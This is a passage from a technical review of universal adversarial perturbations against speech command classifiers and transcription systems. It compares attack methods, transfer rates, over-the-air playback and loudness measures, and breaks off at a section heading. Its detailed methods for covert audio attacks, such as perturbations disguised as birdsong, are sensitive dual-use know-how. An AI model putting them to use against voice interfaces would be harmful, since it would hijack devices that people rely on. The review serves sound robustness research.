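The oldest explanation is that dominant classes occupy larger regions of the input space. The inventors of universal perturbations proposed it for images. Vadillo and colleagues tested it by classifying a million random signals, and the network labelled all of them "silence", which was never a dominant class. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, but random noise at full volume is so unlike a recording that the test is weak evidence about the regions near real speech.

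In a more convincing test with real images, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, built a universal perturbation that made an image network label 90.1% of all pictures "brain coral". Random noise changed the labels of 42.7% of the same pictures, but the network labelled only 0.1% "brain coral". The dominant label also changed when they built the perturbation from pictures of a different class, which would be surprising if the size of each label's region determined which label dominates.

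Vadillo and colleagues' own explanation is that the network recognises the perturbation itself as the dominant class. They followed three quantities while UAP-HC was building each perturbation:

- the fooling ratio
- the share of changed clips that received the dominant label
- the network's confidence in that label when given the perturbation alone

All three rose together, with average correlations between 0.79 and 0.91 during the first pass through the training clips.

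Correlations like these could arise simply because everything grows as the search goes on, so Vadillo and colleagues also ran the process in the other direction. They ignored the clips altogether and searched for a signal that the network would confidently assign to a chosen class $t$:

$$\max_v \; f_t(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_2 \leq 0.1,$$

where $f_t$ is the network's confidence in that class. They made 100 such signals for each of the twelve classes, starting from faint random noise, and then added them to real clips.

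The signals acted as universal perturbations even though the search for them used no recordings. Signals aimed at "left" had a mean fooling ratio of 32.6% and those aimed at "unknown" 30.3%, compared with 16.9% for "yes" and 18% to 26% for the other classes. Most clips whose label changed were assigned the class the signal was aimed at. UAP-HC, which was trained on 1,200 clips, averaged 37.9%, only about five points more than the signals for "left".

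Zhang and colleagues found the same thing in images. Their network's scores for the perturbation alone almost matched its average scores for pictures with the perturbation added. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) found that the effect builds up with depth in image networks. Altered pictures produced much the same activity as clean ones in the early layers, but in the deep layers the activity resembled that for the perturbation alone.

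A third line of evidence concerns the shape of the network's decision boundaries. Vadillo and colleagues checked whether perturbations of audio clips share common directions, as perturbations of images do. They collected DeepFool perturbations for many clips and used singular value decomposition to find the directions these perturbations had most in common. They found no shared directions in the sound wave itself, but in the table of MFCCs, which has 3,960 entries, fewer than about 150 directions captured most of the changes.

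That alone is weak evidence, because random noise also produced concentrated changes in the table. But when added to the tables of real clips, and scaled to match the typical effect of a universal perturbation, the 50 strongest directions from DeepFool had an average fooling ratio of 56.3%, against 18.7% for the 50 strongest from random noise. The DeepFool directions also led mostly to the dominant classes. For 62% of these directions, more than 80% of the changed clips were classified as "left" or "unknown".

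The 56.3% is not comparable with the results for sounds, because Vadillo and colleagues changed the table directly, and there may be no sound that produces exactly those changes. The comparison with random noise is fair, because both sets of directions were applied directly to the table.

These experiments explain how a dominant class works but not why "left" is the dominant one. Vadillo and colleagues conclude that the network is more sensitive to the patterns it associates with some classes than with others. They did not identify those patterns in the sound, and they studied only one network.

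### The same perturbations on a second network

Vadillo and Santana also tested their perturbations on a network they had not used in the search, a ready-made Google model with the same design but different learned weights and a different MFCC computation. Its accuracy was 82.5%, close to the first network's, but it made different errors. For example, it classified only 57% of "silence" clips correctly, compared with more than 99% for the first network.

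The all-class perturbation had a fooling ratio of 38.7% on this network, compared with about 50% on the original. Single-class perturbations transferred much less well, averaging 23%, down from 66%. The one for "no" fell from 84% to 7%, while the one for "yes" was the exception, at 67%. Perturbations for pairs of classes averaged 29%, so transfer improved with the number of classes, as Vadillo and Santana point out. The trend didn't hold for every pair, since the perturbation for "no" and "up" reached only 9%.

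A plausible reason for the trend is that a perturbation for all twelve classes has to rely on patterns that many clips share, and networks trained on similar data may well have learned the same patterns. A perturbation for a single class can exploit a quirk of one network's decision boundary. The all-class perturbation changed the second network's label for only 0.3% of "left" clips, so "left" was probably the dominant class there too.

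Transfer between two such similar networks is a weak test, because an attacker who doesn't know the target usually doesn't know its design either, and knowing that design helps a lot. Zhang and colleagues built a perturbation for images on VGG16, where its fooling ratio was 89%. The ratio was 77% on VGG19, a slightly deeper version of the same design, and between 38% and 49% on three networks of other designs.

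Vadillo and Santana do not report how often random noise of the same size changes the second network's answers, so it is unclear whether the 7% for "no" reflects any transfer. The 38.7% for the all-class perturbation is probably higher than random noise would produce, but the size of the difference is unknown.

### What the results mean for newer models

*Keyword Mamba* (Ding, Dong and Mao, 2025) reports 98.9% accuracy on the same twelve classes. The 2019 network made about 13 times as many errors.

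Like the transformer described earlier, large speech models are easy to fool with individual perturbations. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026) tested three that classify 94% to 96% of clean Speech Commands clips correctly. Under attack, their accuracy fell to between 5.5% and 7.5%. But individual perturbations are much easier to make than universal ones, so this doesn't show that one fixed sound would fool these models.

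The 2019 result is best read as a proof that universal perturbations exist for speech command classifiers, because its numbers come from one network. A newer model might have a different dominant class, and then "left" could be easy to attack and some other command impossible. Which commands are easiest to attack could also change for other reasons. The fooling ratio also depends on the size limit. Ratios rose when Vadillo and Santana scaled up their single-class perturbations, so a figure such as 50% means little without the perturbation size.

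Recent results for universal perturbations on other audio models are mixed. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a single perturbation that made a language model with audio input produce a chosen wake phrase on 61% of Speech Commands clips, while random noise never did. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), imperceptible universal perturbations only slightly impaired models that remove noise from speech.

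Defences have also improved. Mousavi and colleagues trained one of their three models on attacked clips, which raised its accuracy under attack from 5.5% to 82.9% but lowered its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 91.0%. For images, Sun and colleagues briefly retrained seven networks to rely less on a few dominant features. The average success rate of universal perturbations aimed at a chosen label fell from 79% to 3%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. Their method is meant to stop the perturbation from dominating the input, a problem Vadillo and colleagues also found in speech, but Sun and colleagues tested it only on images.

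## Other constructions, and playing the perturbation through a loudspeaker

UAP-HC builds a perturbation clip by clip and tests every change on the whole training set. Other researchers define a single loss and minimize it directly with gradients. Most of them borrowed their methods from work on images, as Zhang and colleagues noted of audio attacks in 2021.

Researchers usually add the perturbation to recordings digitally. Playing it through a loudspeaker while someone is talking is harder, because the attacker can't control the timing or how the room changes the sound.

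### A penalty for every clip that keeps its label

Abdoli and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, look for the quietest signal that gives every training clip a chosen label $t$. Searching under a strict condition on every clip is difficult, so they turn the condition into a penalty. Leaving out a change of variables that keeps the samples in their allowed range, they minimise

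$$20\log_{10}\mathrm{RMS}(v) + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{j\neq t} z_j(x+v) - z_t(x+v),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The root mean square (RMS) is the square root of the average squared sample, so the first term is the perturbation's level in decibels. The second term measures how far the strongest other class is ahead of the target. It shrinks as the target's score rises relative to that class, and stops shrinking once the target leads by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets how much success matters compared with quietness. For an untargeted attack, the second term instead measures how far the correct class is ahead of the strongest other class.

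Each update sums the gradients from a batch of clips, so partial progress on many clips counts, unlike in UAP-HC. The margin $\kappa$ also pushes clips well past the boundary, which should help with new clips that start slightly further from it.

Abdoli and colleagues attacked the network that won a 2017 competition on Speech Commands. They trained the perturbations on 3,000 clips and tested them on about 158,000. The penalty method changed the label of 87.5% of test clips in the untargeted version and produced the chosen label on 85.0% in the targeted one. The greedy algorithm used for images, with a different single-clip attack in place of DeepFool, reached 83.4% untargeted and 85.5% targeted.

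The penalty method's perturbations peaked about 3 dB lower in the untargeted attack and 6 dB lower in the targeted one. But they had slightly more overall energy relative to the speech, even though the first term is meant to reduce energy. Listeners could hear the added noise in both methods' clips, though they still recognised the original sounds.

The penalty method has a clearer advantage when the attacker has very little data. In a test on environmental sounds, Abdoli and colleagues built each perturbation from a single recording and still changed the label of 69.8% of new recordings on average. The rate ranged from 56% for a perturbation built from an idling engine to 80% for one built from a jackhammer. The greedy algorithm stops once its only clip changes label, but the penalty method can keep increasing the margin. Abdoli and colleagues did not repeat this test on speech commands.

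They also prove that the method converges to a solution of the original problem if that problem is convex, and so has no misleading local minima. They acknowledge in a footnote that neural networks are not convex, so the proof does not apply to them.

### Making all the neurons respond

*AudiDoS* (Gong, Ramos and colleagues, 2019) constructs its perturbation without labels. (This Gong is not the designer of the Audio Spectrogram Transformer.) When a network processes the word "right", some of its neurons respond strongly and others barely respond, and the next layer depends on that contrast. AudiDoS searches for a sound that makes all of them respond, so that the pattern carries little information about the word.

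The method adapts an image attack called Fast Feature Fool. If $\ell_k$ is the average size of the responses in layer $k$, it solves

$$\min_v\; -\log \prod_{k=1}^{K} \ell_k(x+v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_\infty \leq \xi.$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so doubling the responses in any one layer increases the total by the same amount. The formula contains no label, so the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the classifier gives.

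Strong responses throughout a network usually caused a wrong answer in practice, though they do not guarantee one. Gong and colleagues attacked a network that sorts clips into all 35 words and misclassifies 3.4% of clean clips. Its error rate rose to 18% with a perturbation at −53 dB relative to the clip's peak, 51% at −39 dB and 95% at −19 dB. These error rates include mistakes the network would have made without the perturbation, so they are slightly higher than fooling ratios would be.

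### Networks that generate perturbations

Iterative attacks are slow because they start from scratch for every clip. A generator network learns during training to turn any clip into a suitable perturbation, and afterwards it needs only a single pass per clip.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*, trained a generator to attack a network that recognises ten commands. The training objective rewards the generator when the network is confident in the attacker's chosen word, and penalises perturbations with a large L2 norm. The generator takes a clip and a learned code for the chosen word as input, so one generator covers all ten words. Its perturbations made the network output the chosen word on 97.8% of clips, and each took 0.05 seconds to generate. An iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner reached 97.9% but took 9.16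 seconds.

Those perturbations are individual ones. To make a universal perturbation, Xie and colleagues kept the trained generator $G_t$ for target word $t$ and replaced the clip at its input with a list of adjustable numbers, $U$. They then adjusted $U$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,L\big(f(x+G_t(U)),\,t\big) + \beta\,\|G_t(U)\|_2\,\big],$$

where $L$ is small when the classifier gives the chosen word a high probability and $\beta$ controls the penalty on size. Once $U$ is fixed, the generator's output is a single sound for each target word. At an average of −30 dB, these sounds produced the chosen word on 89.9% of clips. In effect, the attacker picks the dominant class in advance.

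Xie and colleagues compare this with a fooling rate of 52.8% for UAP-HC. The six totals that Vadillo and Santana published for pairs of commands average 52.7% (computed from the rounded values), so Xie and colleagues may have taken their figure from that earlier paper instead of running UAP-HC on their own network. If so, the comparison mixes different networks, sets of classes and size limits.

The size limits alone could account for much of the gap. Vadillo and Santana kept the L2 norm to at most 0.1, so an evenly spread perturbation could change each sample by only about 0.0008 on a scale from −1 to 1. Abdoli and colleagues let the norm reach 6. Xie and colleagues allowed each sample to change by up to 0.03, nearly 40 times as much as Vadillo and Santana, and AudiDoS allowed 0.01 or 0.02 in its main tests. None of these papers shows how the newer methods would perform under Vadillo and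 Santana's limit.

The generator's perturbations also transferred well. Xie and colleagues built them on one network and tested them on another of a different design, which gave wrong answers on 73.5% of clips. Vadillo and Santana's all-class perturbation reached 38.7% on a network of the same design, though the difference in size limits affects this comparison too. The 73.5% figure also appears to include clips that the second network gets wrong without any attack, and its error rate on unmodified clips is 10.8%.

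### Changing the sound inside a codec

The attack that Bhattacharya and colleagues published in June 2026 also uses a generator, but this one alters the compressed form of a recording instead of computing a sound to add. It works inside a neural audio codec, which has one network that compresses the recording into a compact code and another, the decoder, that turns the altered code back into a waveform. In training, the generator learns to make the classifier choose a given word by a clear margin while keeping the change to the code small.

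Small changes to the code are meant to produce natural-sounding changes in the audio, whereas direct changes to the waveform can leave audible noise. Bhattacharya and colleagues did not test this with listeners or measure how loud the changes were. Their size limit applies to the code and does not translate into a fixed number of decibels.

Against the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, the codec attack produced the chosen word on 77.65% of Speech Commands clips, compared with 96.58% when any wrong answer counted as success. Two generators that work on the waveform produced the chosen word more often, Xie and colleagues' design on 80.77% of clips and the other on 93.56%, but the codec attack was more than twice as fast as either.

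Its large lead over older iterative attacks is less informative. When Bhattacharya and colleagues limited projected gradient descent to ten steps and changes of 0.01 per sample, it produced the chosen word on 12.63% of clips. Xie and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.03 per sample on a smaller network, and the same method succeeded on 96.03%.

The codec attack's generator needs each clip as input and produces a new version of that clip, so the attack is not universal in the sense used here. Bhattacharya and colleagues call their framework "universal" because it applies to several audio tasks. An attacker could use it on a recording or a digital audio stream, but it provides no fixed sound to play while a person is speaking. A codec also changes a clip slightly even without an attack, and Bhattacharya and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy on clips that went through the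 codec without an attack.

### Transcription systems

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara and colleagues kept the greedy algorithm but had to replace DeepFool, because a transcript has no single boundary to cross. For each recording on which the attack did not yet work, they took small gradient steps that made the correct transcript less likely. They stopped when the edit distance between the model's output and the correct transcript exceeded half the correct transcript's length.

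They trained on 5,000 recordings and made the perturbation about nine seconds long, cutting it or adding silence to fit each recording. It succeeded on 89% of new recordings at about −32 dB. The same perturbation succeeded on 42% against a transcription system with a different design.

### What changes in a room

In all the tests described so far, the perturbation starts at the same sample as the clip, but a person can start talking to a device at any moment. *GhostPrefix* (2026), a recent attack on transcription systems, lists the need for this alignment as an unsolved weakness of most attacks that add a sound to speech. Even if the attacker knew when the person would start, distance would affect the alignment, because sound travels only about two centimetres between samples at 16 kHz.

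How much a perturbation suffers from bad timing should depend on whether it was made for one clip or for many. Suppose that at one frequency, within one short window, the speech has amplitude $|X|$ and the perturbation has amplitude $|V|$. The power of the mixture is

$$|X+V|^2 = |X|^2 + |V|^2 + 2|X||V|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the phase difference, meaning how far the two waves are out of step. If $|V|$ is a thirtieth of $|X|$, the last term can change the power by up to 6.7%, while $|V|^2$ adds only 0.1%.

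Someone who has the clip can choose $\theta$ to exploit the last term, but a delay of eight samples is half a cycle at 1,000 Hz and reverses the term's sign. A universal perturbation cannot rely on this term because $\theta$ differs from one speaker to the next. For classifiers that start from the power at each frequency, universal perturbations should therefore lose less of their effect from a tiny misalignment than perturbations made for one clip, but they need to be louder.

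Larger shifts can still make these perturbations less effective. A perturbation can be concentrated in the quiet stretches before and after the word. If the person speaks earlier or later, that part of the perturbation overlaps the word, where it has much less effect.

Playback in a room also changes the sound. Small loudspeakers reproduce some frequencies weakly, walls send back delayed copies, and the microphone picks up background noise. These changes disrupt a perturbation more easily than speech because the perturbation is quieter and its effect depends on a particular pattern. Abdoli and colleagues report that their perturbations did not work well when played over the air.

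Simulating playback can recover part of the loss. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, trained a network to imitate what playback and re-recording do to a sound, and used it while computing attacks on systems that verify a speaker's identity. This raised the success rate after real playback by 17.8 percentage points on average. They made those attacks for individual recordings, so we can't tell from this result how much simulated playback would help a universal perturbation against speech commands.

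### Training for an unknown starting time

The usual solution to the timing problem is to shift the perturbation by a random amount in each training round, before adding it to a clip and computing the gradient. Features that work at only one position help in a few rounds and do nothing or harm in the others, so they tend to disappear over many rounds, leaving features that work at any position. The result is usually a little weaker than a fixed-position perturbation tested at its ideal position, but it keeps more of its effect at other positions.

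Gong and colleagues did this for AudiDoS by rotating the one-second perturbation, so that whatever runs off the end comes back at the start. This matches how they later played it, as a continuous loop. They also occasionally halved the perturbation's amplitude during training, so that the search would cover quieter signals before settling at the size limit.

They then measured the error rate both with the perturbation aligned and as an average over ten rotations of it, in steps of a tenth of a second. They also tested random noise with the same limit on its largest sample. For the tests over the air, a phone next to the classifier's microphone played the perturbation in a loop while another device, about 30 centimetres away, played 100 recorded commands.

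| Test | No attack | Random noise | AudiDoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the computer, −33 dB, aligned | 3% | 24% | 75% |
| In the computer, −33 dB, shifted | 3% | 24% | 63% |
| In the computer, −27 dB, aligned | 3% | 31% | 87% |
| In the computer, −27 dB, shifted | 3% | 31% | 78% |
| Over the air, lower limit, commands from a phone | 37% | 37% | 68% |
| Over the air, lower limit, commands from a portable speaker | 20% | 36% | 72% |
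| Over the air, higher limit, commands from a phone | 37% | 48% | 78% |
| Over the air, higher limit, commands from a portable speaker | 20% | 48% | 74% |

(Shifting random noise makes no difference, so the noise figures for the aligned and shifted tests are the same.)

Misalignment weakened AudiDoS by 12 percentage points at −33 dB and by 9 at −27 dB. Gong and colleagues do not give the same comparison for a perturbation trained without random rotation, so the benefit of training with it remains unknown.

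The decibel figures apply only to the sound files. In the room, the level at the microphone depends on each device's volume and distance. Each over-the-air percentage is based on only 100 commands, so it is uncertain by roughly eight to ten points. The attack clearly still worked when played through a loudspeaker, but small differences between these rows mean little.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations produced a noise that people could notice if they were very close to the attacking device and knew what to listen for.

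### Why random noise belongs in the comparison

Almost any added sound makes a speech classifier worse, so an error rate of 75% doesn't by itself show that the perturbation exploits anything specific about the network. At −33 dB, random noise under the same limit, made without any knowledge of the network, raised the error rate from 3% to 24%. The computed pattern added a further 51 points when aligned and 39 when shifted.

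When the perturbation is played through a loudspeaker, the room also causes errors. The abstract of AudiDoS reports an error rate of up to 78%, but in that test the classifier already got 37% of the commands wrong with no attack and 48% with random noise. The attack's advantage over random noise was 30 percentage points, which is still a large effect but much smaller than the 78% figure suggests.

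The random-noise control is even more important for transcription. When Gong and colleagues attacked a transcription system at −28 dB, AudiDoS raised the share of wrong words from 23.6% on clean speech to 99.9%. Random noise at the same level raised it to 93.2%, so nearly all of the increase required no attack. The gap was wider for the share of wrong characters, which was 81% with AudiDoS and 58% with noise.

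A noise control can be unfair if it matches the perturbation's peak but not its energy. Neekhara and colleagues used uniform random noise with the same peak amplitude as their perturbation. Uniform noise takes all values between the limits equally often, so it has a third of the power of a signal that stays at the limits, or about 5 dB less. Gradient methods tend to push many samples to the limit, so part of an attack's advantage over such noise may come from its greater energy. Matching both the peak and the energy would remove this doubt.

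A random-noise control matters less for targeted attacks. If an experiment tries all nine wrong words as targets for each spoken command, a sound that does not depend on the target can make the classifier label a clip as only one of those words, so its average success rate is at most one in nine, or 11%. Xie and colleagues did not test noise, but the 89.9% success rate they report for their universal perturbations is far above what random noise could achieve.

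### Short sounds and repeating sounds

Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *AdvPulse*, made half-second sounds designed to work wherever they fall within a one-second command. Like AudiDoS, their method averages over random delays, but it tries to make the classifier output a chosen word. They computed a separate sound for each pair of spoken word and target word, 90 in all for ten commands. Each sound has to work for many speakers but only one command, like Vadillo and Santana's single-class perturbations.

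In digital tests, the sounds made the classifier output the chosen word in 96.8% of attempts across all the delays tried. For playback, Li and colleagues also simulated room echoes and background noise during training. The classifier then output the chosen word in 607 of 675 trials (89.9%) in an office and an apartment. Those trials reused a small number of recordings, with three clips for each of five word pairs in each of three arrangements, so they are much weaker evidence than 675 independent tests. In another test, with four people speaking live, the attack failed in 3 of 240 trials.

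AdvPulse disguises its perturbation as birdsong rather than making it too quiet to hear. Li and colleagues played it at about the volume of a phone notification, some 5 to 10 dB below the speech. They report signal-to-noise ratios of 13.7 dB for the version tested digitally and 6.0 dB for the one played aloud. These ratios measure how closely the perturbation matches the original birdsong, not how quiet it is relative to the speech, so they cannot be compared with the −33 dB of AudiDoS. The attack relies on people hearing the sound and not becoming suspicious, but Li and colleagues did not test how people react to it.

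*AudioFool* (2023) handles timing without random shifts. It restricts the search to signals made by repeating a short pattern, with all the frequencies in step at the start of each repetition. If the pattern has length $T$, then

$$v(\tau+T) = v(\tau),$$

so delaying the sound by a whole number of repetitions leaves it unchanged apart from its beginning and end. A shorter pattern tolerates more delays but gives the attacker fewer numbers to adjust.

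The restriction helped against a network that takes the waveform directly as input, where repeating signals had a fooling ratio of about 95%, compared with 73% to 78% for unrestricted ones. It hurt against a network that starts from MFCCs, where repeating signals reached 51% to 53% and unrestricted ones reached 60% to 74%.

The repeating signals worked about equally well against the waveform network whether the attackers had built them for that network (95.7%) or for the other one (95.4%). The signals may transfer very well between networks, or the waveform network may be easily confused by any steady, repeating tone, in which case the optimisation contributed little. A test with random repeating signals of the same power would distinguish the two explanations, but *AudioFool* does not include one.

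Its over-the-air experiment does account for errors caused by the room itself. Before measuring the attack, the researchers retrained both classifiers on clean commands recorded through the air until their accuracy returned to about 92%, so the room alone added no errors. In the AudiDoS experiment, by contrast, playback raised the error rate from 3% to 20% or 37% even without an attack. A real device may also have been trained on recordings made in rooms, which makes the retrained classifiers a more realistic baseline for measuring an attack's effect.

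## Measuring how loud a perturbation is

Researchers compute the relative loudness of a perturbation in different ways. Some compare the highest peaks of the perturbation and the clip, and others compare their total energy. Vadillo and Santana added a comparison of averages and measured the word separately from the quieter sound around it. For the same perturbation and clip, these choices can change the result by more than 30 dB.

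### Three formulas

Carlini and Wagner took the level of a signal from its largest sample:

$$\mathrm{dB}_{\max}(x) = \max_i\, 20\log_{10}|x_i|.$$

The peak relative loudness of a perturbation $v$ in a clip $x$ is then

$$\mathrm{dB}_{x,\max}(v) = \mathrm{dB}_{\max}(v) - \mathrm{dB}_{\max}(x).$$

The original formula lacks the absolute value. Vadillo and Santana added it in 2019 because negative samples have no real logarithm. The measure is the L∞ norm on a decibel scale. Of the 32,000 samples in the perturbation and the clip together, only the largest in each affects the result.

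Mean relative loudness uses the mean absolute amplitude instead. For a signal of $d$ samples,

$$\mathrm{dB}_{\text{mean}}(x) = 20\log_{10}\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}|x_i|\Big), \qquad \mathrm{dB}_{x,\text{mean}}(v) = \mathrm{dB}_{\text{mean}}(v) - \mathrm{dB}_{\text{mean}}(x).$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares power, the average of the squared samples:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(x,v) = 10\log_{10}\frac{P(x)}{P(v)} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|v\|_2}.$$

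Here the clip is on top, so a higher figure means a quieter perturbation. For the other two measures, a lower figure does.

A click in the recording raises the clip's peak, so the peak measure makes a steady perturbation look quieter, even though the click lasts only an instant. The mean, in contrast, understates a perturbation that is loud only briefly. Suppose the perturbation is a click that spans 8,000 samples, with one sample at 4,000 and the rest at zero, and the recording has a mean of 60 over the same stretch. The perturbation's mean is 0.5, which gives a mean relative loudness of −41.6 dB, although a listener would probably hear the click.

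The signal-to-noise ratio squares every sample, so the loudest parts of the clip dominate it. A word with 50 times the amplitude of the background noise has 2,500 times its power, so the background noise barely affects the ratio.

None of the three formulas accounts for pitch or playback volume. When researchers apply them to a whole clip, timing doesn't affect the results either, so moving the perturbation from the middle of the word to the pause before it would leave all three figures unchanged.

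### Where the limit of −32 dB came from

Perturbations are usually limited to about −32 dB by the peak measure. This limit comes from a remark in Carlini and Wagner's 2018 paper on transcription. Their perturbations averaged −31 dB, which they described as roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking.

They offered this only as a comparison, set no limit and reported no listening test. They acknowledged that the measure might not be perfect, but expected any small enough perturbation to be imperceptible. Their perturbations varied widely, with a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB. When they made music transcribe as speech, the average was −20 dB.

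*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* tested five limits on the perturbation's largest sample, from 100 to 400. The resulting perturbations averaged between −42 and −30 dB. The one that succeeded most often on new recordings was at about −32 dB, and the paper repeated the comparison with a quiet room for that level.

Vadillo and Santana then made −32 dB the "maximum acceptable distortion" in their 2019 paper, citing the same comparison. In their 2020 paper, they wrote that earlier work considered levels below −32 dB acceptable. But neither Carlini and Wagner nor Neekhara and colleagues had set such a limit, so it seems to be Vadillo and Santana's own reading of what the field accepted. The 2020 paper also applies the quiet-room comparison to −30 dB, so the same comparison has been used for −30, −31 and −32 dB.

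Later researchers kept using the peak measure. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences, repeats the formula and the comparison at −31 dB. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) constrains relative loudness during the search by writing each sample of the perturbation as $A\tanh(z_i)$, which can never exceed $A$ in magnitude.

The comparison with background noise in a quiet room is weak support for a loudness limit, because people can hear that noise when nobody is talking. They may ignore it because it is familiar, and a perturbation might not be.

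The comparison also mixes average and peak levels. Published levels for rooms and conversations are averages over time, while Carlini and Wagner compared peaks. Peaks in speech rise much further above the average level than peaks in steady noise do. For example, speech might have a peak of 15,000 and a root mean square of 4,000. Uniform noise that peaks 31 dB below the peak of that speech has a root mean square only about 24 dB below the speech's root mean square.

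Carlini and Wagner cite Steven Smith's 1997 textbook, *The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing*, for the comparison. A table in its chapter "Audio Processing" lists normal conversation at an absolute sound level of 60 dB. A sound 30 dB quieter would be at 30 dB, but the table doesn't list a quiet room or any other example at that level.

Listeners could usually hear Carlini and Wagner's perturbations. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), people compared clean recordings with versions altered by Carlini and Wagner's method and judged them identical only 24% of the time, compared with 85% when the two recordings really were identical.

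### Measuring the word and the background separately

Because a universal perturbation can also fill the quiet stretches around the word, Vadillo and Santana divide the clip into a vocal part and a background part. The vocal part is a continuous stretch from sample $a$ to sample $b$ that holds about 95% of the clip's energy:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=a}^{b} x_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2} \approx 0.95.$$

Everything before $a$ and after $b$ is background. They compute peak and mean relative loudness in each part, which gives four figures per clip. Clips in the "silence" class have no vocal part.

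By this definition, the background always holds about 5% of the energy. If the two parts are equally long, the background's root mean square is only about 13 dB below the vocal part's. Room noise in a clean recording is much quieter than that, so the background part must also include the faint beginning or end of the word. This raises the background's level and makes the perturbation look quieter than it is in the real pauses.

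An invented clip shows how much the measures can differ. For simplicity, the split falls exactly at the edges of the word, and the two parts are equally long. The speech has a peak of 15,000 and a mean of 3,000. The background has a mean of 60 but contains one click of 4,500. The perturbation has a peak of 100 and a mean of 20 in both parts, which is realistic for Vadillo and Santana's size limit.

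| Measure | Whole clip | Vocal part | Background part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak relative loudness | −43.5 dB | −43.5 dB | −33.1 dB |
| Mean relative loudness | −37.7 dB | −43.5 dB | −9.5 dB |

The whole-clip peak measure compares the perturbation's peak of 100 with the clip's peak of 15,000, so the perturbation easily passes the −32 dB limit. It also passes on the background peak measure, at −33 dB, because the click sets the background's peak. Without the click, that peak would be 200 and the measure would give −6 dB. The click hardly affects the background mean measure, which gives −9.5 dB because the perturbation's average amplitude is 20, a third of the background's 60.

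Averaging over the whole clip would not reveal the problem, because the speech raises the mean to 1,530. The signal-to-noise ratio would not reveal it either. If the root mean square is 4,000 for the speech and 25 for the perturbation, the ratio is about 41 dB, and removing all the background noise would change it by less than 0.01 dB.

### How loud the Basque perturbations were

Vadillo and Santana's single-class perturbations were very quiet by the usual measure. The figures below, from their 2020 paper, are averages over five perturbations per class, measured on clips that were not used in the search.

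| Class | Mean peak relative loudness | Clips below −32 dB |
|---|---|---|
| left | −48.1 dB | 99.0% |
| on | −46.3 dB | 96.2% |
| stop | −43.9 dB | 96.1% |
| right | −43.3 dB | 95.2% |
| no | −42.6 dB | 93.1% |
| off | −42.0 dB | 94.0% |
| go | −41.9 dB | 93.3% |
| unknown | −41.4 dB | 90.2% |
| down | −40.6 dB | 90.6% |
| yes | −40.6 dB | 90.5% |
| up | −40.2 dB | 89.2% |
| silence | −29.5 dB | 48.0% |

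Vadillo and Santana write that more than 90% of clips pass in every class except "silence", though this slightly overstates the share for "up". Fewer "silence" clips pass because they are so quiet. The all-class perturbation was louder, averaging between −36 and −38 dB on the spoken classes and −24 dB on "silence".

"Left", "on", "stop" and "right" have the quietest perturbations in the table and the lowest mean fooling ratios of the spoken classes. This fits the general rule that louder perturbations fool the network more often, but a single perturbation's peak is a poor predictor of how often it fools the network. For "up", the perturbation with the best training result averaged −49.2 dB, about 9 dB below the mean for all five, yet it fooled the network about as often as they did. For "left", the best one averaged −38.4 dB, nearly 10 dB above the mean. Each comparison uses the same clips,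 so these gaps come entirely from the perturbations' peaks, even though all the perturbations had the same energy limit.

Measuring the vocal and background parts of each clip separately gives a very different result. In the vocal part, nearly all clips are well below the −32 dB limit by both measures. In the background part, the perturbations are still acceptable by peak, but the great majority of clips exceed the limit by mean. About half are above −20 dB, more than 12 dB over the limit. The all-class perturbations show the same pattern.

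Failing this test doesn't prove that a perturbation is audible. The −32 dB figure came from comparing room noise with speech, which doesn't justify using it to compare a perturbation with room noise. A sound 20 dB below the noise around it can be hard to hear, especially if the noise covers the same frequencies. Vadillo and Santana write only that the perturbations could be highly detectable in those parts. Clips with a background mean near 0 dB are stronger evidence of audibility than those just above −32 dB. In their later listening test, people detected the perturbations in most of the quieter clips.

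### The audio demonstrations

Vadillo and Santana published two sets of sound examples, one for each paper, and reported each example's level by both methods. The first set is on a page called *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Command Classification*, and the second is on their page for the listening study.

| Usual measure (peak, whole clip) | Their measure, first set | Their measure, second set |
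|---|---|---|
| −25 dB | −7 dB | −9 dB |
| −30 dB | −11 dB | −13 dB |
| −32 dB | −8 dB | −7 dB |
| −35 dB | −8 dB | −8 dB |
| −40 dB | −19 dB | −19 dB |

An example exactly at the customary limit is therefore about −7 or −8 dB relative to the background, similar to the invented clip. Both pages describe such perturbations as easily detectable.

The two measures rank the examples differently. In the second set, the perturbation in the −32 dB example is 2 dB quieter than the one in the −30 dB example by the usual peak measure, but 6 dB louder by the background measure. In the first set, two examples are both at −47 dB by the peak measure but at −25 and −35 dB by the background measure. No fixed correction to the peak measure could therefore reproduce the background figures.

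In both sets, the example that reaches −32 dB in the background is at −50 dB by the usual measure. Lowering the customary limit to −50 dB would require cutting a perturbation's amplitude to about an eighth, which would make it fool the network on fewer clips. These are single examples chosen for demonstration, so they don't show the typical difference between the measures.

### Where the split fails

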